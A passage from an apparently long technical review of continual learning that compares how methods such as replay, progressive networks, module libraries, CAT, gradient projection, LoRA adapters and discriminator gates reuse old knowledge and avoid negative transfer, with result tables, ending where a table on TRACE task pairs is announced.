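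LP-FT, which Chen and colleagues used only with pretrained networks, didn't fit the pattern. It trains the new readout on frozen features before fine-tuning the whole network, so that a random readout doesn't send misleading corrections back through the features. Its features were better than FOMAML's, although it forgot slightly more of the earlier tasks in the sequence (4.5 points against 4.4 on Split CIFAR-100). Chen and colleagues point out that LP-FT remained better at classifying ImageNet pictures, so it had forgotten less if ImageNet counts as an old task. That explanation is plausible, but they also trained LP-FT with steps a tenth the size, which alone might have preserved the features.

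### Why both results can be right

Wołczyk and colleagues measured how well a network learns under restrictions, while Chen and colleagues measured how good its features are without them. A network can have good features and still learn poorly when restricted.

Chen and colleagues' results show both effects. On Split ImageNet, replay cut forgetting from 55 points to 28, and networks that forgot less generally had better features. But accuracy on each new task right after full training was 69.7% with replay, compared with 72.2% with fine-tuning. On Split CIFAR-100, the two were almost equal (81.0% and 81.3%), so replay doesn't always lower new-task accuracy much.

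Chen and colleagues repeated the test by fine-tuning a copy of the whole network on the few examples, still without a penalty. The correlations remained high on Split CIFAR-100 and Split ImageNet but were weak on CIFAR-100 Superclasses. These results suggest protecting the stored knowledge and letting a separate, unrestricted network use it to learn the new task. Progress & Compress does roughly this, which may be why its active column did well on Atari, where EWC failed.

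However, a probe always has a new readout, so it can't detect the harm from conflicting readouts that Hiratani's formula describes. Chen and colleagues accept that remembering more would probably hurt if tasks conflicted, but say that conflicting tasks are very rare in their experience. Their benchmarks hardly test this, because successive tasks contain either the same classes in different years or different classes.

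### Comparing with untrained features

Chen and colleagues didn't subtract the score of a probe on an untrained network, so their results rank the methods without showing how much a network gained from its earlier tasks. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* includes this baseline. Probes on untrained features scored 97.2% on Split MNIST, 84.5% on Split Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 18.5% on Split CIFAR-100. Better features could therefore raise the Split MNIST score by at most 2.8 points.

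The study's own system has two halves, loosely modelled on the hemispheres of the brain. One half favours retaining earlier learning and the other favours learning new material. After each task, the system enters a "sleep" phase, in which each half trains on examples the other has stored or generated.

On Split MNIST, this system had only 1.2 points of forgetting, compared with 79.5 for fine-tuning. But its probe scored 91.5%, lower than both fine-tuning (92.9%) and untrained features. On Split Fashion-MNIST, all eight methods gained 11.1 to 12.8 points over untrained features, whether they forgot nothing or almost everything.

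The Split CIFAR-100 results fit Chen and colleagues' claim much better. Among the five methods that used networks with 11 million weights, those that forgot less always had higher probe accuracy. Learning without Forgetting had the least forgetting (4.6 points) and the highest probe accuracy (67.8%), while EWC had the most forgetting (81.6 points) and the lowest probe accuracy (52.7%). All five networks used early layers that were pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen, so part of the gain over untrained features probably comes from that pretraining.

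Learning without Forgetting had little forgetting mainly because it learned so little. On Split MNIST, where the network had to choose among all ten digits without knowing which task a picture came from, the method showed no forgetting but finished with an accuracy of 24.2%. A network that learned only 0 and 1 would score about 20%, also without forgetting. On Split CIFAR-100, the method's final accuracy was 10.8%. Its features may have stayed useful because later tasks hardly changed them.

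### Large pretrained models

Large pretrained models can often retain old tasks with little loss of performance on new ones, at least with replay. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained two robot models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, to imitate demonstrations of a series of tasks. In two of these series, plain fine-tuning lowered success on earlier tasks by 56 to 76 percentage points. Replaying a fifth of the old data removed nearly all of this loss and lowered success on newly learned tasks by 0.2 to 5.8 points. EWC hardly reduced forgetting, and in one series it lowered GR00T's success on new tasks by 14 points. Because these results include no baseline trained from scratch, they don't show whether learning the earlier tasks helped with the new ones.

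According to the same paper, a model that forgets little may still have learned poorly. With replay, a Pi0 model without pretraining forgot as little as the pretrained one, but its average success rate was 66%, compared with 86% for the pretrained model. A large drop in success on old tasks also doesn't prove that the useful features are gone, because the pretrained models needed only a little fine-tuning to recover skills they seemed to have lost.

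Replay isn't always necessary. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that pretrained robot models learned well and forgot little under plain sequential fine-tuning when they were trained by trial and error with LoRA adapters.

Language models show the same difference between replay and restricting the weights. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) froze various parts of a model while teaching it new facts. In every case, the model forgot less only when it also learned less. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), replay kept a Mistral model's accuracy on old material at 97.8%, compared with 5.4% without replay, and slightly raised its accuracy on new material, from 92.4% to 93.8%. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model can even generate the replayed text itself if it has enough capacity for both old and new material.

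Better retention doesn't show that old knowledge helped with the new task. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that distillation in language models steadies training but doesn't supply knowledge for the new task.

Replay can help the new task considerably. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained small language models on web text, then on a limited amount of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing more web text into the second stage made the models better at the new material, even though the total number of training steps stayed the same. Without replay, a model would have needed up to 1.87 times as much new data to do as well, but only 1.09 times as much for code.

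Replay helped most when the first stage contained none of the new material. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the code into the first stage, replay no longer helped. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to navigate websites. Replaying general instructions improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset did.

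Kotha and Liang suggest two ways replay could have helped the models other than by making them remember more. Fine-tuning is unstable for the first few steps, and replay makes it slightly less so. A model that trains only on a small dataset also tends to overfit it, learning accidental details of the examples, and mixing in other text throughout training may limit this. Either effect could improve performance on the new task even if the model reused nothing it had learned from the old text.

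## By which methods is old knowledge reused, and how is the harmful part kept out?

A method that protects old knowledge and lets a new part of the network draw on it must specify what to store after each task, what the new task can read, and what it can change. It also needs a way to leave out old knowledge that doesn't fit. In *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025) point out that knowledge shared by all tasks becomes less effective when the tasks are very diverse, while task-specific knowledge lets a learner select what to use.

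### Reading old features without changing them

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave every task its own network, called a column. Once a column has learned its task, its weights never change again. The next task gets a new column with random weights. Each layer in it receives the features from the layer below in its own column, and also from the same level in every older column. Layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

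$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ stands for the layer's features, $W_{k,i}$ for the column's own weights, and $U_{k,j,i}$ for the weights on the side connections from column $j$. The function $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training changes only the $W$ and $U$ of the newest column.

Suppose the first column has learned to tell 0 from 1, and the second is learning to tell 2 from 3. The second column can use the first column's curve detector by raising the weight on the side connection from it, and ignore the hole detector by lowering the weight on that detector's connection to zero. It can't damage either detector, so the network forgets nothing. However, someone has to specify which task each picture belongs to.

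Progressive networks become large as tasks are added. If every layer has $n$ features, the first column needs $n^2$ weights per layer, the second needs $2n^2$ because of its side connections, and the tenth needs $10n^2$. Ten tasks take $55n^2$ weights per layer, compared with $10n^2$ for ten separate networks. Running the tenth column also requires running the other nine. Rusu and colleagues found that each added column used less of its capacity than the last, so pruning could probably slow this growth.

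The method was tested on altered versions of Pong, other Atari games, and 3D mazes. The table gives the median area under the learning curve as a percentage of the area for a single column trained from scratch.

| | Pong versions | Atari games | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network, only the readout retrained | 7 | 21 | 85 |
| Old network, fully fine-tuned | 160 | 110 | 112 |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 131 | 95 | 108 |
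| Two columns, the first trained on another game | 169 | 112 | 115 |

A random first column contains no knowledge, yet it raised the Pong score to 131, so some of the apparent transfer must come from having a bigger network. On Atari, two columns did hardly better than fine-tuning by this measure, though they preserve the old skill, which fine-tuning destroys. Adding more columns raised the median slightly, to 116 with four. Progressive networks showed positive transfer in eight of the twelve new Atari games and negative transfer in two.

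The two harmful cases are surprising because a new column doesn't have to use any old features. Rusu and colleagues measured how strongly each network's decisions depended on the features in each column. Transfer was worst when the new column relied entirely on old visual features and learned none of its own, and best when it added new features to the old ones. They suggest that old features can lead quickly to a mediocre solution that training then can't escape, or that a player that already performs well enough stops exploring. A network that can ignore old features may therefore still use them when they hurt learning.

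*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested progressive networks again, on task sequences each made from the modes of one Atari game. Their forward transfer, measured by the area between the learning curves, was 0.21 on Freeway and 0.06 on Space Invaders, compared with 0.53 and 0.65 for plain fine-tuning. The modes of one game are so alike that fine-tuning needs to make only small adjustments to a copy of the old network, while a new column in a progressive network starts from random weights and has to learn to use the old columns' features.

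### Choosing from a library of modules

A progressive network connects every new layer to every old one, whether or not the old one is relevant. In *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020) describe a system that selects which old parts to reuse. They divide an image network into seven modules, each a group of layers, and keep the modules from earlier tasks in a library. For a new task, the system creates a random module at each of the seven positions and searches for the best combination of old and new modules, training only the new ones. It then adds the new modules from the best combination to the library and discards the other new modules.

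There are too many combinations of modules to try them all. If ten earlier tasks shared nothing, there would be eleven modules to choose from at each of seven positions, giving $11^7$, or more than 19 million, combinations. Veniat and colleagues therefore use two shortcuts. First, only new modules can follow a new module, so the system reuses the early part of an old network and relearns the rest. Second, the old modules all come from one earlier task. To choose that task, the system runs the new pictures through each old network and classifies each picture by the label of the picture with the most similar features. It then takes modules from the network that gives the best accuracy. The system trains the seven remaining candidates side by side and keeps the one that does best on pictures set aside for checking.

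Veniat and colleagues also built a benchmark in which the last task of each sequence has a known relation to the first. They measure transfer as the final accuracy on the last task minus the accuracy of a network trained only on that task.

| Last task | EWC | Progressive network | New first layer only | Module library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task again, with much less data | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
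| First task again, with much more data | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| First task with a new background colour | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| First task with its labels shuffled | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Unrelated task | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Memory used (megabytes) | 7.3 | 48.2 | 2.5 | 11.6 |

The module library never did noticeable harm, because it could always build a completely new network. It gained nothing when only the background colour changed. The obvious remedy is a new first module followed by old ones, but the first shortcut rules that out. A method that retrains only the first layer did very well on that task and badly on most of the others, so how well each method works depends on which part of the task changes.

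On a sequence of 100 tasks, the library's average accuracy was 18 percentage points above that of separate networks, with less than half the memory. The later tasks tended to have little data, and old modules help most on such tasks. On two standard benchmarks with plenty of data per task, the library shared no modules and so became a set of separate networks. Because it has to choose among candidates, the library also used about five times as much computation as separate networks on the benchmark with known relations, although the candidates can train in parallel.

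The choice of earlier task was essential. When Veniat and colleagues picked one at random, the system learned not to share anything.

### Testing a task before sharing its weights

Ke, Liu and Huang (2021), in *Continual Learning of a Mixed Sequence of Similar and Dissimilar Tasks*, keep all tasks inside one network of fixed size. Their system, CAT, learns a mask for each task, which marks the units (single features) that the task needs. Every unit has an adjustable number $e$, and its mask value is

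$$m = \sigma(s\,e)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The scale $s$ starts close to zero, which puts every mask value near 0.5, and rises to 140 in each pass through the data. A unit with $e = 0.1$ then has a mask value of almost exactly 1, and one with $e = -0.1$ a value of almost exactly 0. In this way training can adjust the mask gradually and still end with a yes-or-no answer for every unit.

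When a new task $t$ arrives, CAT tests each earlier task $k$ in turn. It switches on only the units in $k$'s mask, freezes them, and trains a small readout on the new data. It also trains a reference network on the new task from scratch. Task $k$ counts as similar if the first model makes smaller errors on data set aside for checking:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_{k\to t})\right] < \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_{\varnothing})\right]$$

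This test is almost the definition of positive transfer, used as a step of the algorithm. The new task can read any earlier task's units, but it can change them only if the earlier task passes the test. An attention mechanism then learns how much weight to give each similar task and combines their features for a second readout.

The test isn't quite fair, because the reference network is half the size of the other model. This makes the reference easier to beat, so CAT may accept tasks that a full-sized baseline trained from scratch would reject. The number of tests also grows quickly, and for a sequence of 30 tasks, CAT trains 435 of these small readouts.

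Ke and colleagues mixed ten similar tasks with ten or twenty dissimilar ones. In one experiment, each similar task was to read a different person's handwriting. Separate networks averaged 0.524 accuracy on these tasks, and CAT averaged 0.610 just after learning each one. In another, each similar task was to tell whether a particular celebrity was smiling. Separate networks averaged 0.607, and CAT averaged 0.687. That dataset has only 110 test pictures, so CAT got about nine more right.

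This came with lower scores on dissimilar tasks. On groups of CIFAR-100 photographs, CAT scored 0.548, while separate networks scored 0.586. A similar method that uses masks only to protect old knowledge scored 0.569, so about half of the loss probably comes from fitting all the tasks into one network. The rest may come from sharing between dissimilar tasks.

Ke and colleagues removed the test to see what it contributes. On the sequence with ten people's handwriting and ten dissimilar tasks, average accuracy was 0.771 with the test, 0.734 when CAT treated all earlier tasks as dissimilar, and 0.189 when it treated them all as similar. The drop to 0.189 seems to require CAT's attention mechanism as well as indiscriminate sharing, because plain fine-tuning, which also lets every new task change everything, scored 0.729 on the same sequence. The mechanism may contribute because its readouts depend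 on the features of many old tasks, which later training keeps changing.

### Protecting directions instead of units

Masks treat each unit as either protected or free, while gradient projection blocks only certain changes to a layer's weights. To correct an error on an example, training changes the weights along the direction of that example's input to the layer. Gradient projection removes the part of each change that lies along the inputs of old tasks, so the layer's responses to those inputs do not change.

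Suppose a learner has the two weights $(1, 0)$, and all its old inputs had zero in the second place. A new example has the input $(1, 1)$ and the correct answer 3. Ordinary training would raise both weights equally. Projection cancels the change to the first weight, so only the second weight rises, until the weights are $(1, 2)$. The learner then outputs 3 for the new input and still outputs 1 for the old input $(1, 0)$.

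The method has to store the old directions. Orthogonal gradient descent, an early version, stores gradients, which are the directions in which old examples would have moved the weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that memory and computation both grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. Storing a thousand gradients for a network with a million weights means storing a billion numbers. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) cuts this by orders of magnitude by storing only the main directions of each layer's inputs, which it computes once at the end of each task.

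Even so, the free directions run out. A layer with 100 inputs has 100 directions, so if every task uses up ten new ones, the eleventh task can't change that layer. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) says that such methods work worst, or fail, when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *TRGP*, give an extreme case with two very closely related tasks. The new task has the same inputs as the old one with their signs reversed, and the same right answers. For the learner with weights $(1, 0)$, the new task could be the input $(-1, 0)$ with the right answer 1. The learner answers −1. It needs to change its first weight, but that change lies entirely along the old inputs, so projection removes all of it and the learner never gets the right answer.

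TRGP's remedy is to let the new task rescale what the old task learned. It first takes a batch of new examples and calculates how the weights would change without any protection. For each layer, it measures how much of that change falls within each old task's directions, and it selects the old tasks with the largest share. Selecting just one was enough for a considerable improvement. The new task then uses the weights

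$$W_{\text{new}} = W - WBB^{\top} + WBQB^{\top}$$

where the columns of $B$ are the selected task's directions and $Q$ is a small matrix trained on the new task. The formula takes out the old task's part of the weights and puts back a rescaled version. In the example, $B$ is the first direction and $Q = -1$, which turns the weights into $(-1, 0)$ and gives the right answer. The old task keeps using $W$ itself, so it loses nothing. The learner has to keep a $Q$ for every new task and selected layer.

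This test needs one pass over a batch, so it takes far less computation than CAT's. But it shows only that two tasks use similar inputs, not that their answers agree. Under Hiratani's formula, similar inputs with different answers can be the most harmful combination, so avoiding harm depends on $Q$ learning to correct the old answers.

CUBER, the method introduced in *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2022), also stores the old task's gradient and checks in each layer whether the new task would push the weights in a similar direction. If the two tasks' inputs hardly overlap in a layer, CUBER uses strict projection. If the inputs overlap but the directions disagree, it protects the old weights and rescales them as TRGP does. If the directions also agree, it allows changes to the old weights but penalizes large ones. On several benchmarks, learning new tasks improved performance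 on old ones without replay. However, a well-trained network has almost no gradient left on its old task, so the stored direction may be mostly noise.

*Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) relaxes the protection differently, by allowing changes at an angle to the old directions. All these relaxations are based on the view that strict protection prevents useful transfer as well as forgetting.

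### The same ideas as adapters

Large language models are too big to copy for every task, so engineers apply these ideas to adapters instead. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's fixed weights:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

The matrix $A$ picks out a few directions of the input $x$, and $B$ turns them into a change to the output. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains nearly 17 million weights. An adapter that uses eight directions adds about 65,000 weights, or 0.4% of the number in $W$.

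Engineers keep adapters orthogonal by requiring each new $A$ to read input directions at right angles to those of all earlier ones. This approximates gradient projection, using the old adapters' directions in place of the old tasks' inputs. An old input may still have a component along the new directions, in which case the new adapter changes the model's response to it. A layer with 4,096 input dimensions has room for 512 adapters of eight directions each. Training on a new task can use the older adapters' outputs if they stay switched on, but it can't correct their errors.

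With routing, a small network called a router decides how much each adapter contributes to a given input:

$$h = Wx + \sum_i g_i(x)\,B_iA_ix$$

The router can exclude a harmful adapter by setting its weight $g_i$ to zero. However, it has to learn which adapters fit, and it may later forget how to choose them for old tasks. Storage also grows by one adapter per task.

Merging adds the adapters together, usually with fixed weights, into a single change to $W$. The model then takes no more compute to run however many tasks it has learned, but it can't switch off an adapter for a particular input. For example, a contracts adapter might associate "discharge" with the end of an obligation, and a medical one with leaving hospital. Averaging them applies some of each association to every input, whether legal or medical. The engineer also has to merge the products $BA$, because adding the $A$s and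 $B$s separately gives $(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)$, which includes the terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$ that weren't trained on any task.

Two robot results from 2026 suggest that these methods don't always help. Zhou and colleagues' routed experts did not speed up learning, and the pretrained models in *Simple Recipe Works* did well when LoRA adapters were simply trained on one task after another. A large pretrained model may already contain most of the knowledge that could transfer from one task to another.

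### Filtering the source data

If the learner still has the old data, it can leave out the harmful part before it affects the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues do this with a discriminator gate, which weights each source example by how well it would fit the target task.

The right weight follows from the definition of an average. Let $P_S(x,y)$ and $P_T(x,y)$ be the probabilities of meeting picture $x$ with label $y$ in the source and in the target, and let $\ell$ be the model's error on that pair. Then

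$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\ell(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]$$

So if a pair is four times as common in the target as in the source, it should count four times. Nobody knows these probabilities, but a second network, the discriminator, can estimate their ratio. It learns to tell whether a pair comes from the source or the target. Given equal numbers of both, the best possible discriminator outputs $D = P_T/(P_T+P_S)$, and a little algebra gives

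$$\frac{P_T}{P_S} = \frac{D}{1-D}$$

A discriminator output of 0.8 gives a weight of 4, 0.5 gives 1, and 0.1 gives about 0.11. The discriminator needs the label as well as the picture as input, because a photograph of a mug labelled "keyboard" looks normal without its label.

Wang and colleagues tested the gate by corrupting the source data. They distorted each Amazon product picture with probability $\epsilon$ and, independently, gave it a random label with the same probability. At $\epsilon = 0.7$, only about 9% of the pictures undergo neither change. The table shows DANN's accuracy on the camera photographs, with and without the gate, when 30% of the training photographs have labels. It also shows the negative transfer gaps, where a positive number means harm.

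| Corruption $\epsilon$ | DANN | Gap | DANN with gate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | −1.5 | 89.0% | −10.3 |
| 0.3 | 73.3% | +6.5 | 82.6% | −2.8 |
| 0.7 | 70.2% | +8.9 | 81.3% | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 51.3% | +28.4 | 80.6% | −0.9 |

A badly corrupted source lowers performance by 28 points without the gate but does no harm with it, because the algorithm then falls back on what it can learn from the target alone. Some of the improvement comes from the full version also using the labels to align the features of the two collections. In a separate test, the gate alone accounted for less than half of the total gain.

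The gate depends on labelled target data. With no labels, it changed average accuracy by 0.1 points, because the discriminator had no target labels to compare with the source labels. It added an average of 9.4 points when 10% of the photographs were labelled and 16.7 points when half were.

The gate can also discard too much source data or keep too much. Wang and colleagues compared it with an "oracle" version of DANN that knew which pictures they had corrupted and left those out. At $\epsilon = 0.7$ the two did equally well. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, with 10% of the labels, the oracle reached 85.4% and the gate only 60.7%, so the gate failed to exploit a great deal of useful source data.

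A lifelong learner that has kept only its weights can't use this method. One that replays old examples could weight them similarly, choosing examples that help it learn the new task as well as remember old ones.

### Why stronger reuse brings more gain and more harm

Wang and colleagues also compared several transfer methods on eight pairs of collections with heavily corrupted sources. The three methods in the table all try to make source and target features look alike. DAN matches their statistics, while DANN trains against a discriminator. ADDA also trains against a discriminator, but it gives each collection its own feature network, which lets it match the features more closely.

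| Method | Accuracy without gate | Gap | Accuracy with gate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 49.8% | +0.1 | 54.6% | −4.7 |
| DANN | 47.0% | +3.0 | 57.4% | −7.4 |
| ADDA | 45.5% | +4.4 | 59.5% | −9.6 |

All three would score about 50% without the source. The better a method was at matching, the more harm it did with an unfiltered source, and the more it gained once the gate had removed the worst of that source. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strong method matches the target to everything in the source, including the wrong parts. GTA, a method that generates images, is an exception, as it came out ahead even without the gate.

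In the benchmark of Veniat and colleagues, EWC gained about 0.3 on each of the three tasks where old knowledge was useful and lost 0.3 and 0.4 on the other two, for an average of +0.04. A learner that starts afresh every time scores zero on all five. Strong reuse is therefore worth the risk only if enough of the coming tasks resemble the old ones, which is seldom clear in advance. The module library averaged +0.14 because it could select modules separately for each task, so a good selection step improves the balance of gains and losses. However, selection requires extra computation, and its quality depends on the test used to make the choice.

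### Choosing what a new task starts from

FAME, a framework that Sun and colleagues developed at the University of Alberta and partner institutions, uses a short trial at the start of each task to decide what old knowledge to reuse. It is meant for agents that learn by trial and error. It has two networks, a fast learner that learns the current task and a meta learner that stores knowledge from all the tasks so far.

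When a task ends, FAME saves a sample of the situations the fast learner met and the actions it chose. In some experiments, this sample was 1% or 2% of the task's data. The meta learner then trains to choose the same actions in the same situations, for this task and all earlier ones. FAME uses only these two networks and a fixed-size store of examples, so the resources it needs hardly grow with the number of tasks.

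When a new task arrives, the fast learner has three possible starting points: the meta learner, its own weights from the last task, and random weights. FAME lets each of them act in the new task for a while and compares their average rewards, $V^M$, $V^f$ and $V^r$. Formally, it tests the hypothesis

$$H_0:\; V^M \le \max\{V^f, V^r\}$$

If a statistical test shows that the meta learner is better than both alternatives, FAME uses it as the starting point. Otherwise FAME compares the other two. Sun and colleagues say that picking the option with the highest average usually works well, and that a strict statistical test matters mainly where safety is at stake. In the robot experiments, the trial took ten episodes, and the fast learner also trained on the data.

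Some versions of FAME learn the values of actions instead of a policy, so they can't copy the meta learner's weights. Instead, a penalty early in training discourages the fast learner from departing from what the meta learner would do. With either method, the old knowledge mainly affects the start of training, and its influence may fade later.

| Forward transfer | Fine-tuning | PackNet | FAME |
|---|---|---|---|
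| Small Atari-like games | 0.13 | Not tested | 0.16 |
| Freeway, seven modes | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Space Invaders, ten modes | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Robot arm, ten tasks | −0.27 | −0.19 | −0.00 to +0.02 |

(Starting afresh for every task scores zero. The last entry covers two versions of FAME.)

Where fine-tuning already works, FAME adds little to the speed of learning but retains old tasks far better. In the small games, it selected the meta learner 95.1% of the time when it had stored data about the next game. However, each sequence had seven tasks drawn from only three games, so at least four were repeats, and recognising a familiar game is much easier than judging a new one.

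On the robot arm, FAME avoided the harm that fine-tuning did, but it learned no faster than a robot that started from random weights each time. There may have been little to gain, since fine-tuning and PackNet both did harm on these sequences, though they had scored about +0.2 on the sequence in *Continual World*. The trial may also measure the wrong thing. It measures how well an old policy performs before any training, but a policy that fails at first can still be a good starting point for learning. Wołczyk and colleagues found that a robot gained most by carrying over its critic, and comparing early rewards doesn't measure how useful the old critic would be.

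## Can helpful and harmful sources be told apart before training?

The surest way to find out whether an old task will help with a new one is to train on the new task with and without the old one and compare the results. *Taskonomy* (2018) reports that doing this for 26 image tasks took about 3,000 networks and 47,886 GPU hours, or more than five years on a single GPU.

A lifelong learner can't train from every source each time a task arrives. With 20 old tasks, it would need 20 trial runs and a baseline trained from scratch before it could choose a source. CAT, the module library and FAME reduce the computation by training something small or running a short trial. A transferability estimate needs even less, because it uses the data and an existing model to predict how much a source will help, without training on the new task from each source.

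### What the estimates compare

The simplest estimates compare the tasks' inputs. *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (2020) runs each dataset's texts through a pretrained language model and averages the features, then treats datasets with similar averages as close. A measure like this ignores the labels, so it would give a distance of zero between two tasks that use the same images of digits, even if one task is to separate odd from even and the other is to separate 0–4 from 5–9.

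Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, include the labels. Their distance is the least total effort needed to turn one dataset into the other, as if the examples were heaps of earth to be moved. The cost of moving an example with input $x$ and label $y$ onto one with input $x'$ and label $y'$ is

$$d = \sqrt{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 + W(\alpha_y,\alpha_{y'})^2}$$

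Here $\alpha_y$ is the collection of all inputs with label $y$, and $W$ is the distance between two such collections. If two pictures are 3 units apart and their classes are 4 units apart, their combined distance is 5. The method doesn't use label names, so it can compare digits with clothes. It also gives the two digit tasks a distance above zero, because they group the pictures differently. But if a new task merely swaps the names "odd" and "even", the distance is zero, which is badly wrong for a learner that keeps its old readout, though right for one with a new readout.

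On five collections of small pictures, this distance correlated strongly with how much the source helped. Handwritten letters were the closest source to MNIST, closer than another collection of digits, and they also helped the most. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on one text dataset and then on another, using 100 examples per class from the second. The distance again predicted the results, but many sources made BERT drastically worse. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi suggest that training on the wrong text first may destroy some of what BERT learned in pretraining.

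*Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) compares tasks by the sizes of their gradients. It takes a network pretrained on ImageNet, trains a new readout for each task, and calculates the same importance values $F_i$ that EWC uses. Averaging these values within each feature detector gives a list of how much the task relies on each one. Two tasks are close if their lists are similar.

The closest task was not always the best source. In one test, Achille and colleagues chose among networks specialised in identifying different groups of species. Choosing the network from the closest task gave 42.5% more error than the best possible choice, while always using the general ImageNet network gave only 30.2% more. They then corrected the distance to favour harder source tasks:

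$$d(a \to b) = d_{\text{sym}}(a,b) - 0.15\,d_{\text{sym}}(a,0)$$

The last term measures how far the source is from a trivial task. With this correction, the excess error fell to 10.0%. The researchers think very similar tasks can be too simple to produce good features.

For language datasets, *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that importance values ranked sources better than dataset size did, even when the values were estimated from statistics the optimizer already keeps. Dataset size is a useful comparison because simple rules can be hard to beat. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) tested scores that rate pretrained image networks by how well their features fit the new task's labels. The best of these, LogME, averaged 0.57 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true ranking. A fixed list that mostly put bigger networks first, whatever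 the new task, averaged 0.91.

### Whether there is anything to gain

Even a perfectly chosen source can't help much with a task that the learner already does about as well as it can. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, Meng and colleagues therefore set three conditions for transfer: the new task must have headroom, the benefit must survive training, and the source must be suitable. They define headroom as

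$$\text{headroom}_t(N) = S_t(N_{\max}) - S_t(N)$$

where $S_t(N)$ is the accuracy on task $t$ after training on $N$ of its own examples, and $N_{\max}$ is 500.

Researchers trained LoRA adapters for the version of the language model Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. On NumGLUE-cm, a set of arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 0.397 with 10 training examples to 0.588 with 500, a gain of 0.191. Adding examples from a well-chosen source task to the 10 raised accuracy by 0.066, or 35% of that gain. The model did about as well as it would have with 20 examples of the new task, so the added examples saved only about ten labels.

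The benefit shrank as the target data grew but stayed positive on this task. On the other four tasks scored by accuracy, the gains were smaller and turned into losses once there was no room left to improve. The Amazon pictures in Wang and colleagues' study became harmful in much the same way.

A benchmark that leaves little room for improvement can make every transfer method look useless. On a widely used series of 15 language tasks, training on ten times as much target data raised accuracy by only 0.02 on average, and the best of fourteen ways of reusing old adapters raised it by 0.005. Meng and colleagues had earlier measured far larger gains on this series, but about 97% of the apparent benefit came from a fault in how they evaluated merged weights.

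Larger models also have less to gain from transfer. With 7 billion weights, even the best source, chosen with hindsight, gave no improvement on the eight tasks studied most closely. Many models in everyday use are much larger, so transfer between tasks this easy may rarely matter for them, though harder tasks could leave more to gain.

Headroom, which Meng and colleagues treat as a limit on transfer, is only a practical limit. A model could in principle learn more from a source with a million relevant examples than it does from 500 target examples.

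### Whether the benefit survives training

Meng and colleagues then compared different ways, which they call carriers, of using the same source. One carrier used the source's adapter only as the starting point for training on the new task. Another pulled the weights towards the source's weights throughout training, using a uniform penalty of strength $\mu$. A third mixed source examples into the training data. They tested the carriers on five pairs of tasks, each pairing a target with its best source.

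| How training uses the source | Average accuracy | Share of the gain from replay |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.4472 | None |
| As starting weights only | No lasting gain | None |
| As a constant pull, $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.4526 | About two thirds |
| As replayed examples | 0.4547 | All |

The source's adapter gave the model an early lead, but further training erased it. Replay and the constant pull maintained the source's influence throughout training, but a stronger pull, with $\mu = 1$, reduced accuracy to 0.4410, worse than using no source.

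These differences are tiny. The entire gain from replay is 0.0075, or fewer than four questions on a 500-question test. In related measurements by the same researchers, the standard error across repeated runs was 0.002 to 0.010. The ranking of the methods is plausible, but "two thirds" is a very rough figure.

The result also doesn't hold for all networks. Yosinski and colleagues found that copied layers could improve an image network even after full fine-tuning. Wołczyk and colleagues found that their robots benefited from starting with an old critic, but they measured the benefit as the area between learning curves, which counts an early lead even if it later disappears.

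### Which sources helped and which did harm

Meng and colleagues measured all 56 ordered pairs of the eight tasks in TRACE, a language benchmark. Five of the tasks cover financial text (FOMC), science questions (ScienceQA), two kinds of arithmetic (NumGLUE-cm and NumGLUE-ds) and judging opinions (C-STANCE). The other three are summarising meetings (MeetingBank), completing code (Py150) and simplifying German news (20Minuten).

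For each pair, they trained a fresh adapter on an even mixture of source data and 50 target examples, and compared it with an adapter trained on the target examples alone. The table shows the change in loss on five of the targets. A negative number means the source helped by lowering the loss, and a positive number means it harmed.

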